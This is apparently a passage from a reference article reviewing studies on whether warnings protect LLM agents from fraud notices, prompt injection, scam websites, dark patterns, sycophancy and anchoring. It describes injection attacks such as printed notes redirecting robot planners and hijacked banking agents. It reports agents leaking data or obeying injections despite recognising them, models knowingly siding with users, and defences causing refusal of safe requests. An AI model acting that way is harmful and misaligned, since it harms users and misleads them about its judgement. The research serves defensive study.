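In these trials the user had asked for the action, so the models may only have been obeying. To check, Kanaan and colleagues ran a version in which the user forwarded the details of the notice and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and Gemini's fell from 28% to 1%. Correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. The models acted on 67% of the notices they distrusted when the user asked for the action and 27% when they were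 left to decide, so obedience seems to explain much of the gap between judgement and action, but not all of it.

Another control tested what happens when a notice becomes less believable. GPT-4o rewrote 395 false notices with spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent capital letters, keeping every claim and request. The average rating fell by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The models still acted on 64.6% of the rewritten notices they rated 1 or 2. If that drop in rating prevents so few harmful actions, a warning that works only by making an input look more suspicious can't be expected to prevent many more.

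The gap appears with real attacks as well as invented notices. On 204 real ones, taken from fact-checking archives and a collection of scam text messages, the four open-weight models acted on 65% to 99% of the attacks they rated 3 or lower.

### What a warning did to actions

Kanaan and colleagues then added a 44-word warning that messages about urgent administrative deadlines, account verification or fees are a common route for fraud, and that the model should verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting. Compared with an unrelated message, the warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen3 14B, the reduction was 2 points and not statistically significant.

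The researchers also tried two prebunks, one of which used examples in the same style as the attacks. Neither did better than the bare warning in any of the five models.

The warning also made some models less likely to act correctly on genuine notices. Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its correct actions on genuine notices fell from 89% to 48%. The table shows d′ with and without the warning. These values are this reference's own calculations, which apply the formula from the earlier worked example to the published rates.

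| Model | Harmful actions | Genuine actions | d′ for actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 1.78 → 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 1.08 → 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 1.74 → 1.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 1.37 → 1.07 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% | cannot be calculated |

These figures are rough, especially for the Gemma models. A rate of 99% means only one or two failures in 196 trials, and one more or fewer would change d′ noticeably. Even for Gemini and Llama, chance could produce drops of this size. The calculation gives no sign that the warning made the models better at choosing which notices to act on, though it doesn't establish that they got worse. The cut-off clearly moved, by about 1.1 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.8 for Llama.

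The warning and both prebunks made all five models better at rating genuine notices as more credible than false ones, raising AUC by 0.02 to 0.20. Qwen3 14B's ratings improved even though it still acted on almost every notice. Models can therefore get better at judging notices without getting better at deciding which ones to act on.

One comparison in the same study fits the sceptics' view less well. Kanaan and colleagues found that only the prebunks reduced expressed belief more than harmful actions. The bare warning reduced both by about the same amount, so it did affect behaviour, but models given it also carried out many fewer genuine tasks.

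The wording of the warning may explain some of the lost genuine tasks. It told the models to verify claims through an official channel, but none of the four tools was made for checking claims. A model that followed the warning strictly could do little except stop. An agent that could look up the organisation's real website might lose fewer genuine tasks, though the experiment did not test this.

In another intervention, the researchers reminded the model, before the request, of the rating it had just given, without adding any information about fraud. This reduced harmful actions by 16 points on average compared with no intervention, about as much as the warning did. In Gemma 2 9B, the reminder reduced harmful actions from 83% to 56%, while the warning reduced them only to 79%. If the models had mainly lacked the ability to recognise suspicious notices, reminding them of their own ratings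 should have had little effect.

An earlier, smaller study in the same paper is more favourable to prebunks. It used 20 notices written by the researchers, with five attempts at each. In Gemma 2 27B, the warning reduced harmful actions from 77% to 44%, and a prebunk with one worked example reduced them to 23%. Genuine actions fell only from 98% to 90% with the prebunk. By the same calculation as before, the prebunk raised d′ from about 1.3 to 2.0, so the model chose its actions better. The other two models did not show this advantage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful actions was 20% with the warning and 32% with the prebunk, and both substantially reduced genuine actions. Kanaan and colleagues treat the larger study as their main evidence.

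They also fine-tuned two models on how to act. The training set paired 249 false notices with a refusal and 249 genuine ones with the correct action. The test used the 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests.

| Model and test | Harmful actions, before → after training | Genuine actions, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% |
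| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

With the rating step, d′ for actions rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 in Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 in Gemma, again by this reference's own calculation. The warning produced no comparable rise in the main study. Training of this kind has the model practise the decision itself, with the same four tools that appear in the test, rather than describing an attack and leaving the model to work out what to do.

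Even so, the protection depended partly on the rating step. Without it, both trained models acted on many more attacks, and Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that its improvement over a comparison model trained only on genuine requests was uncertain. The comparison model acted on about 98% of the attacks, more than the untrained model did, so practice at using tools seems to make a model more likely to use them. Adding a prebunk to the defensively trained models, with the rating step in place, reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9% in Llama and 7.4% in Gemma. But actions on genuine requests fell to 76.0% and 71.6%, and the researchers advise against combining prebunks with defensive training.

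### Agents that know the risk

The gap also appears when nobody is attacking. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested agents that could cause damage through carelessness, for example by deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether the user needed them. They built 328 cases from simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, and turned each case into three tests. In the first test, the model reads a general description of the situation and judges whether the action is risky. In the second, it makes the same judgement after reading the full record of the run. In the third, it is placed in the run just before the risky action and continues from there.

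All nine models passed at least 98% of the first tests. They passed 60% to 88% of the second and only 5% to 26% of the third. Most of these models date from 2024, but DeepSeek-R1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, had a similar gap.

The first two figures may make the models look better than they are, because the tests contained no harmless cases. The cases also came from runs that had already gone wrong, which makes the third figure worse than it would be in everyday work. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but these two problems seem unlikely to explain all of it.

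Tang and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was a safety prompt with detailed guidelines for the agent. The other was a verifier, a separate copy of the same model that reviews each proposed action and can send it back with criticism. Another copy first rewrites the situation in general terms, because the models judged risks best in that form. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Recognises the risk in a record | Acts safely, no safety prompt | Acts safely, safety prompt | Acts safely, verifier |
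|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The safety prompt helped a great deal, which counts against a strong version of the sceptical view. It also raised the agents' helpfulness scores, so the gain did not come from refusing to work. But the verifier did better in every model, and it had no new knowledge because it was the same model in a different role. Shi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4.1 handled prompt injection far better as a screen than as an agent.

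In the more recent *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) include the legitimate cases that Tang and colleagues left out. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then sent agents to shop, book or download something on them. They tested six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the agent could pay or hand over any data.

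When the researchers asked the agents to look around a site and say whether it was a scam, the agents recognised 88% to 100% of the scam sites and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the legitimate ones. When given an ordinary task on the same sites, they fell for the scams 11% to 35% of the time. The gap was widest for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which identified 98% of the scams when asked and wrongly flagged 6% of the legitimate sites, but fell for 35% of the scams while working.

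Some agents in *ScamWorld* mentioned the suspicious condition and went ahead anyway. They sometimes treated the user's original request as permission to accept any extra terms the site imposed. One agent paid a $150 deposit to a private owner although the site stated that the money would not count towards the rent. Kanaan and colleagues measured a similar effect from direct requests. A one-sentence warning made the *ScamWorld* agents less likely to fall for a scam, but also less likely to complete tasks on legitimate sites.

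In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) gave four models a user's personal details and sent the models to 91 fake websites. They counted the sessions in which highly sensitive data, such as a card number or social security number, reached the attacker. With no guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked such data in 54.5% of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in 93.1%, with the other two models in between.

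The team then tried three kinds of guidance. The average leak rate across the models fell from 72.7% to 62.4% with a one-line privacy reminder, to 51.9% with a checklist of phishing signs, and to 49.4% with an instruction to stop and reflect before submitting anything. The effect varied widely by model. The checklist reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's leak rate from 54.5% to 19.1%, while none of the three brought Llama 4 Scout's below 77%.

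Even with the instruction to reflect, agents that had described a site as suspicious still submitted sensitive data in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% for agents that had voiced no suspicion. Roy and colleagues emphasise the first figure, but it also matters that agents leaked data only about half as often when they had voiced suspicion. Suspicion may not have caused all of that difference, since the sites that aroused it may have differed in other ways.

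Timing also complicates the comparison. Llama 4 Scout wrote the sentence quoted in the paper's title after it had sent the social security number and card details. An agent that becomes suspicious only after submitting the form has judged too late rather than ignored its own judgement, and a warning at the start of the task could in principle make it suspicious sooner.

### Mentioning a note and obeying it

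In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two steps separately. They tested three models that choose a robot's next action from a photograph of its workspace. The task was to put fruit in the correct basket, with a printed note on the table meant to redirect the robot, for instance by imitating an instruction from its operator. The models saw 20 such notes in different arrangements, and each gave a short explanation with its choice.

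Almost all of the successful attacks (99.9%) came with an explanation that mentioned the note. The attack success rate is therefore very close to a product of two numbers:

P(attack succeeds) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies once it mentions it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
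| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Gemini mentioned the note much more often than GPT-4o but complied less often when it did, and the two had similar attack success rates. Qwen did better on both measures. If a warning only made a model more likely to notice the note, the model would mention it more often, and attacks would succeed more often unless the rate of compliance after a mention fell enough to compensate.

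The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so the numbers in the table had to agree with it. The second number probably overstates how often a model obeys a note it has noticed, because a model can notice a note without mentioning it. The models had to name the basket before explaining their choice, so a model that followed the note had a reason to mention it, while one that noticed the note and ignored it could easily leave it out.

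The same study also contains a strong result in favour of warnings. The researchers told the models that the workspace might contain printed text and that they should ignore any instructions in it. Attack success fell to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen, and the robots still did their ordinary task. Besides helping the models recognise an attack, this warning specified exactly what to do with the text. It suited a task in which the robot never needed to read. A robot that sorts medicines by their labels would have to decide which text to follow, and Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may impair such tasks.

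### Recognition on request

To establish that a model can recognise a manipulation, researchers usually ask it, but the question itself may prompt the suspicion. The clearest example comes from *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026), in which models ranked products, jobs and holiday rentals for a user. One listing described its item as free of something made up, such as a fictitious cosmetic ingredient, which a fabricated search result linked to serious harm. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved that listing up the ranking, while GPT-5.4 generally did not.

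When the researchers asked directly, seven of the eight models identified the search result as fake in at least 98% of trials, and the eighth did so in 80%. Most also recognised that the invented thing did not exist. But the models almost never pointed out the manipulation while ranking. When the fabricated text arrived as a search result, a model used to label their 1,600 explanations found such a remark in 2.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out the manipulation most often, in 6% to 10% of its explanations depending on the type of listing. In one case it called the text fabricated but still promoted the listing.

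Davidson and colleagues found that the models were less able to tell real things from invented ones than their answers to the direct question suggested, which weakens the case for the obvious remedy of telling a model to check whether unfamiliar things are real. They asked the models to score how real various things seemed, mixing the invented ones with genuine ingredients and laws. The AUC was at least 0.98 for genuine things that had been well known for decades. It was only 0.56 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, for those that first became public after February 2026, by which time the models' training data had ended.

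So a model that correctly calls an invented ingredient fake might well say the same of a genuine new one. Part of the apparent gap between knowledge and action here is a tendency to say "fake" when someone raises the possibility. A general warning would probably trigger the same tendency during the task and penalise honest sellers of new products. This weakens the sceptics' claim that models already recognise the attack, but it also gives little support to warnings.

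The result doesn't apply to every kind of attack. When asked, the agents in *ScamWorld* rarely called legitimate sites scams, so they could tell those scams from honest businesses. The models' explanations also don't reliably show what influenced them. When a model in the advertising study cited the invented thing to justify a higher or lower rank, the actual change in rank didn't match its explanation in about 30% of cases.

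### When partial protection is worth having

People who favour warnings can accept nearly all of these results and still use warnings, since extra caution can be worth its cost in missed tasks. Let p be the share of requests that are false, H the cost of a harmful action and M the cost of a genuine task left undone. A warning pays for itself when

p × (fall in harmful actions) × H > (1 − p) × (fall in genuine actions) × M

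If one request in a hundred is false, the rates that Kanaan and colleagues measured imply that the warning is worth using for Gemini 3.6 Flash if a harmful action does more than about 185 times as much harm as a missed task. The threshold is 81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 35 for Gemma 2 27B. A stolen password could easily do that much harm, but a wrong calendar entry probably wouldn't. If one request in ten is false, the thresholds fall to about 17, 7 and 3.

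On this reasoning, a developer could show the warning only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or the release of passwords. The models' behaviour suggests that the warning would also work best there. In Gemma 2 27B, it reduced harmful actions from 34% to 6% on password and payment notices, but only from 98% to 82% on logistics notices.

Sceptics reply that a developer who cares about those actions has better options than a warning. Roy and colleagues recommend intercepting sensitive data on its way out, with a check that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Tang and colleagues built a verifier that reviews an action before the agent carries it out. Such checks take more engineering and computing than a few lines of text, and they can block legitimate actions too. A developer can also use them alongside a warning, in which case the warning's added benefit has to outweigh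 only the tasks it causes the agent to miss.

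## The case that naming a bias or attack can do nothing or make things worse

A warning could also backfire. An instruction such as "ignore the countdown timer" mentions the timer again, and any text in a model's input can affect its output, even if it follows the word "ignore". The warning may therefore strengthen the timer's influence and move the model further towards what the manipulator wants. It may also make the model overcorrect and reject a real discount because it resembles a fake one.

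Most of the evidence comes from experiments on biases, which are relevant because persuasion often works through them. Anchoring pulls an estimate toward a number seen earlier, and a shop uses it when it prints a high "original" price beside the real one. Framing changes an answer by changing how the question is presented. When a model defers to its user, an attacker who is the user may need only a confident claim. But the link between these experiments and attacks is an inference, because the experiments below contain no attacker and a skewed estimate is a less serious failure than a stolen password.

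### Telling a model not to take sides

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user regardless of the merits of the case. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether an instruction could eliminate it. They assembled 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over cleaning, with each party's account of the same facts. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, one labelled as the user's side and one as the other party's. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else, so any change in the verdict was due to which party was labelled as the user.

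A verdict's log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the model names one party and not the other. With no instruction, a party's log odds were higher when that party was the user, by 16.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and by 9.34 in GPT-4.1. An increase of 9.34 multiplies the odds by about 11,000.

Telling Qwen not to be sycophantic had little effect. The shift stayed above 11 under this instruction and under two others, which told the model to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. In GPT-4.1, the instruction not to be sycophantic changed the shift to −5.94, so the average bias was smaller but ran against the user. The other two instructions left GPT-4.1 favouring the user by 2.5 to 6.6. These figures don't show how many verdicts changed, because a model that is already almost certain can become much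 more certain without changing its answer.

Christian and Mazor also tried hiding which party was the user. They gave a fresh copy of the model the same dispute with the parties labelled by random letters, then showed the copy's verdict to the original model before it gave its own. Both models tested usually adopted the copy's verdict, and they were much less sycophantic than under any of the instructions. GPT-4.1 kept the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. Other reasons for overriding the copy wouldn't easily explain why a model did so more often when the verdict went against the user.

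The researchers wrote the redacted disputes themselves. When the models could choose whether to call a copy, Qwen almost never did so in these disputes, and the calls the models made often left out necessary information. Blinding also requires that someone knows what to hide and that the task still makes sense without it. A dispute still makes sense without the words "my side", but an agent can't answer an email it hasn't read. PromptArmor, the defence by Shi and colleagues that deletes injected instructions before the agent sees them, applies the same principle where the harmful part can be cut out.

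### The same ban, with and without a method

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also told models not to be sycophantic, but they compared the bare instruction with a longer prompt. They used contested yes-or-no questions from debate websites, each followed by a hint of the user's opinion, from "It might be the case" to "It is certainly the case". The hint contained no evidence. Their score compares how often a model says yes when the user suggests yes and when the user suggests no:

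S = log₁₀ [P(yes, when the user suggests yes) ÷ P(yes, when the user suggests no)]

A score of 0 means the user's hint makes no difference. At 1, the model answers yes ten times as often when the user suggests yes, and below 0 it tends to answer the opposite of what the user suggests.

The plain instruction told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, so both kinds of backfiring have now appeared in experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, though its score never reached zero. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when the models were generally under the most pressure.

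The longer prompt contained the same ban, followed by ten worked examples. In each, the model notes what the user suggests, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, decides from general knowledge, and then answers. The table shows the scores when the user claimed certainty. The scores without a defence are averages over four phrasings of the hint, so the comparison is approximate.

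| Model | No defence | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

The longer prompt also tells the model not to be sycophantic, so a prompt can include those words and still work. Why it worked better is less clear. The plain instruction allowed a one-word answer, while the longer prompt let the model write out its reasoning, which may have helped whatever the steps were. The examples may have mattered too, since half of them end with an answer that contradicts the user. Even the longer prompt could cause overcorrection. When the user sounded only fairly sure, Haiku was close to neutral without a defence but moved to −0.24 with the longer prompt.

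Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded when Bhalla and Gligorić added actual evidence for or against a claim, so in that model, at least, the improvement was not just a general resistance to changing its answer.

### Numbers that models could not ignore

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) ran an early test of telling models to ignore something. They asked OpenAI's models of the time to predict things such as the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and then one forecaster's prediction, either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions differed by 15.3 degrees, almost the full 16 degrees between the predictions. When the prompt told GPT-4o to ignore the forecaster, the averages differed by 15.6 degrees.

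The published results imply that, across the twelve questions of this kind, GPT-4o's answers moved on average by 78% of the distance between the two predictions without the instruction and 88% with it. GPT-4's moved by 88% without it and 89% with it. The increase for GPT-4o may be due to chance or to the instruction's wording. The instruction told the model to disregard the forecaster's number but called the forecaster an expert, which the hint didn't, so it may have made the number seem more authoritative.

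Asking the models to reason step by step or to reflect on their answers didn't help either. Showing GPT-4 both predictions did help, and its average answer in the Ottawa example was then 68.5°F. This worked on the eight questions where one prediction was too high and the other too low, but a manipulator has no reason to supply the second prediction.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tried a general caution instead of a ban. For 60 questions, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure. For another 40, they mentioned an irrelevant number, such as the one a slot machine had stopped on. They counted a question as anchored if the answers shifted by a statistically significant and fairly large amount.

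Telling the models to think cautiously raised the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. With only 100 questions, changes this small could easily be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit. Llama did best with a prompt that told it to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value and gave it space to do so, which lowered the share to 24.7%. In Qwen, the same prompt reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions from 43.3% to 34.5% but raised it on the questions with irrelevant numbers from 35% to 50%, leaving the total almost unchanged at 40.8%.

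Reasoning helped one of the two models tested in 2025, but neither of the two that Lou and Sun had tested earlier. The prompts may explain some of the difference. A model that simply reasons step by step can start from the forecaster's number, whereas Huang and colleagues asked for a standard that doesn't depend on that number. Models trained to reason at length were also susceptible to anchoring. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 25.0% of the questions, compared with 27.3% for GPT-4o.

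### Forbidden words

The most literal version of the argument comes from psychology. People who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in nine open-weight models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their prompts set a topic, such as farm animals, and forbade a word, such as "sheep". After up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of distracting text, they measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word next.

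The distracting text was related to the topic, grammatical filler, or repetition. In most models, the forbidden word was much more likely soon after the ban than after the longest distractors. Related text produced the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. The rebound usually halved within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

To find out where the effect arises, the team disabled the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. These components determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the early layers tended to make the forbidden word less likely, while the heads that made it more likely by the largest amount were in layers 12 to 17 of 32. Mann and colleagues interpret this to mean that the early layers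 suppress the word and a few later heads partly undo the suppression.

The reported figures don't isolate the effect of the ban, though. A ban has to mention the banned word, and a word often becomes more likely soon after it has appeared in a text. The figures compare moments soon after a ban with moments long after it. The useful comparison would be with a prompt that mentions sheep but allows them. The amplifying heads may just copy recent words, as some heads do in any text.

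Even a real rebound would be weak evidence about attacks. When a model is told not to write "sheep", writing the word is itself the failure. A warning about false urgency is different, because having that idea more available might help the model recognise a countdown as a trick. To obey the attacker, the model would still have to act, for example by choosing the product or sending the payment. The concern applies better to a warning that spells out the forbidden action, such as one listing an account that the agent must never pay. Mann and colleagues also measured the probability of a single word, so their result may differ in written replies.

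### Agents with a warning and more hijackings

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it tested attacks on agents. It used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor. There were 576 cases, combining 16 user tasks, nine attacker's goals and four styles of injection. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent was hijacked, meaning that it used the tool the attacker wanted.

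| Defence | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 81.9% | 99.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 99.7% | 86.3% | 99.7% |
| Marking outside text | 98.8% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 99.3% | 83.0% | 99.8% |
| Keyword filter | 98.4% | 86.5% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 99.8% | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| Second model as judge | 100.0% | 83.9% | 99.1% |

Only one of the six defences is a plain warning. With the warning, Qwen3-14B was hijacked 25 more times, a borderline statistically significant increase. The number of failed attacks on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 15 to two. Almost every attack on Mistral 7B succeeded with or without the warning.

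Zhu and colleagues attribute the increases to "adversarial distraction", in which a defence distracts the agent and leaves it easier to hijack, but they didn't test this explanation. Naming the attack can't be the general cause, because all six defences raised the rate in Qwen3-14B, including a keyword filter and a paraphrase, which can work without mentioning attacks to the agent. The warning also raised the rate less than three of the other defences did.

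The results may depend more on the models than on the defences. The judge gave Qwen2.5-14B no protection, whereas the GPT-4.1 screen in PromptArmor caught nearly every injection. Repeating the user's request, which nearly halved attack success in Shi and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1, didn't help here either. These figures give developers who run agents on small open-weight models good reason to worry, but they don't show what a warning would do in a stronger model.

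### What defences cost

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured how eleven jailbreak defences affect the ordinary work of six open-weight models from 2024. Most of the defences filter, rewrite or check text. The two closest to warnings are the self-reminder, which Xie and colleagues had tested on ChatGPT in 2023, and PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. Both concern safety in general, so their results don't show what happens when a prompt names a specific attack.

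The table shows how often four of the models answered unsafe requests and how often they fully refused safe requests that contained alarming words.

| Model | Unsafe answered: no defence | Self-reminder | PriorityGoal | Safe refused: no defence | Self-reminder | PriorityGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 21.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 9.6% | 20.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 27.8% | 10.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
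| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 33.5% | 7.5% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 18.5% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

PriorityGoal made the first three models more cautious with both safe and unsafe requests, the familiar shift in the response criterion. With either instruction, Qwen2 answered more unsafe requests and refused fewer safe ones, so instructions meant to increase caution seem to have reduced it. The self-reminder's changes on unsafe requests amount to a few prompts in each of these models. But in Llama 3.1 8B, PriorityGoal raised the share of unsafe requests answered from 7.5% to 25.6%, which is hard to attribute to chance.

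The tests used plain unsafe requests, not jailbreaks, so the results don't contradict the large reduction that Xie and colleagues found in jailbreaks of ChatGPT. But they show that a safety instruction can weaken refusals that already worked.

Both instructions lowered accuracy more than their wording would suggest. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81% with no defence, 48% with the self-reminder and 8% with PriorityGoal. Qwen2 fell from 80% to 2% with PriorityGoal, while Mistral 7B lost only one point with the self-reminder. A sentence about safety can't remove a model's ability to do arithmetic, so the lowest scores may reflect refusals or answers in a form that the test didn't accept, and users would get no solution in either case.

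Both instructions needed little computation. By comparison, SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt, increased delay and energy use by more than 400% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a filter that rejects statistically unusual text led to full refusals of 43% to 45% of ordinary user requests. This is a reason to doubt their suggestion that general-purpose assistants start with simple filters like this one because they preserve accuracy.

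### Whether only bare prohibitions fail

People who favour warnings can reply that most of these failures come from bare prohibitions such as "Do not be sycophantic", which forbid a result without explaining how to avoid it. A good warning, on this view, describes the manipulation or gives the model something to do. The longer prompt in *SWAY* supports this argument, as does Llama's improvement when it had to set its own criteria. The fraud warning that Kanaan and colleagues tested also supports it. That warning gave models something to do and didn't increase harmful actions in any of them, although some models also left more genuine tasks undone.

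Another experiment by Christian and Mazor counts against the reply. They gave the same two models 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the model's answer when the prompt mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log odds.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
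|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only this redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the two fullest instructions moved them furthest. The last instruction gave the model a clean version of the case, but the model still didn't answer as it would have if it had seen only that version.

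By another measure the last instruction worked, since with it neither model's answers differed significantly by race or gender. But the models' overall tendency to say yes also changed, with GPT-4.1 becoming more favourable to everyone and Qwen less favourable. Someone who measured only the gap between groups would miss this change and call the instruction a success.

Some bare prohibitions also work. Samarakoon and colleagues successfully used one when they told models controlling a robot to ignore any instructions in printed text. How much a warning explains may matter less than what the model has to do to comply. The robot can ignore an instruction on a note by not following it, but to ignore a forecast, or the fact that one party is the user, a model has to work out what it would have answered without that information. The models in these experiments were bad at this.

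If that is right, even a short warning should work fairly well against planted instructions and poorly against an inflated "original" price. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested don't fit this pattern. They only had to not follow an injected instruction, but most carried it out. These small models may have been too weak to benefit from any warning, as the small open-weight models were when Han and colleagues told them to distrust misleading documents.

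## Does a more specific warning protect better?

A developer who warns an agent has to choose how much detail to include. More detail should help an agent that lacks information about a trick, but do little for one that has the information and doesn't act on it.

Earlier results are mixed. A definition of prompt injection helped GPT-3.5, which lacked that knowledge, and a warning placed around a many-shot attack nearly stopped it, but Kanaan and colleagues found that prebunks prevented no more harmful actions than a bare warning did. Exact instructions complicate the comparison because they also remove a decision the agent would otherwise have to make. If they work much better than definitions, sceptics can also cite that result in support of their view.

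### Three levels of warning

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, from October 2025, compares three levels of warning. The researchers built TrickyArena, four test websites with dark patterns they could switch on and off, and gave six web agents tasks on them. With one dark pattern active, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

The researchers then tested three versions of a warning added to the end of the task. The general version told agents to watch for deceptive design. The intermediate version gave examples, such as pop-ups and hidden costs. The specific version described one trick and how to avoid it, for instance by opening "more options" on a free-trial pop-up and choosing "I don't want benefits".

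The specific version did best, but agents still fell for 43.0% of the dark patterns. The reported reduction from the baseline was 31.8%. If that is a relative reduction, like most of the changes reported in the study, the baseline was about 63%; if it means percentage points, the baseline was about 75%. Agents also completed more tasks with the specific version than with any other, though only 39.4%.

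The test was small, with two scenarios and three runs per prompt. In one scenario, agents had to buy the cheapest film from a shop that showed a free-trial pop-up and slipped a warranty into the cart. In the other, they had to summarise an article on a news site with a sponsored advertisement.

The published wordings don't fit these scenarios well. Of the eight specific warnings, three concern the health website's data-privacy pop-up, one names a laptop warranty, and none mentions the advertisement. If agents received warnings about tricks that weren't on the page, a correct instruction might protect them better than the 43.0% suggests. But a developer could write such an instruction only after inspecting the site.

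### Six descriptions or the right one

*DECEPTICON*, from December 2025, is a much larger test. Its main set has 600 generated tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and each website contains one dark pattern. The patterns fall into six categories:

- Sneaking adds costs or products that the user didn't request.
- Urgency hurries the user with timers or warnings about low stock.
- Misdirection uses confusing wording or design.
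- Social proof cites the supposed behaviour of other customers.
- Obstruction makes an unwelcome choice laborious.
- Forced action demands an unrelated step, such as creating an account.

The researchers tested two defences on four models. The first added definitions and examples of dark patterns from across categories to the system prompt and told the agent to avoid them. The second described only the category present on the website, told the agent that this trick had been detected there, and advised it on how to deal with it. The table shows how often the dark patterns succeeded.

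| Model | No defence | General list | Only the category present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 64.1% | 46.6% |

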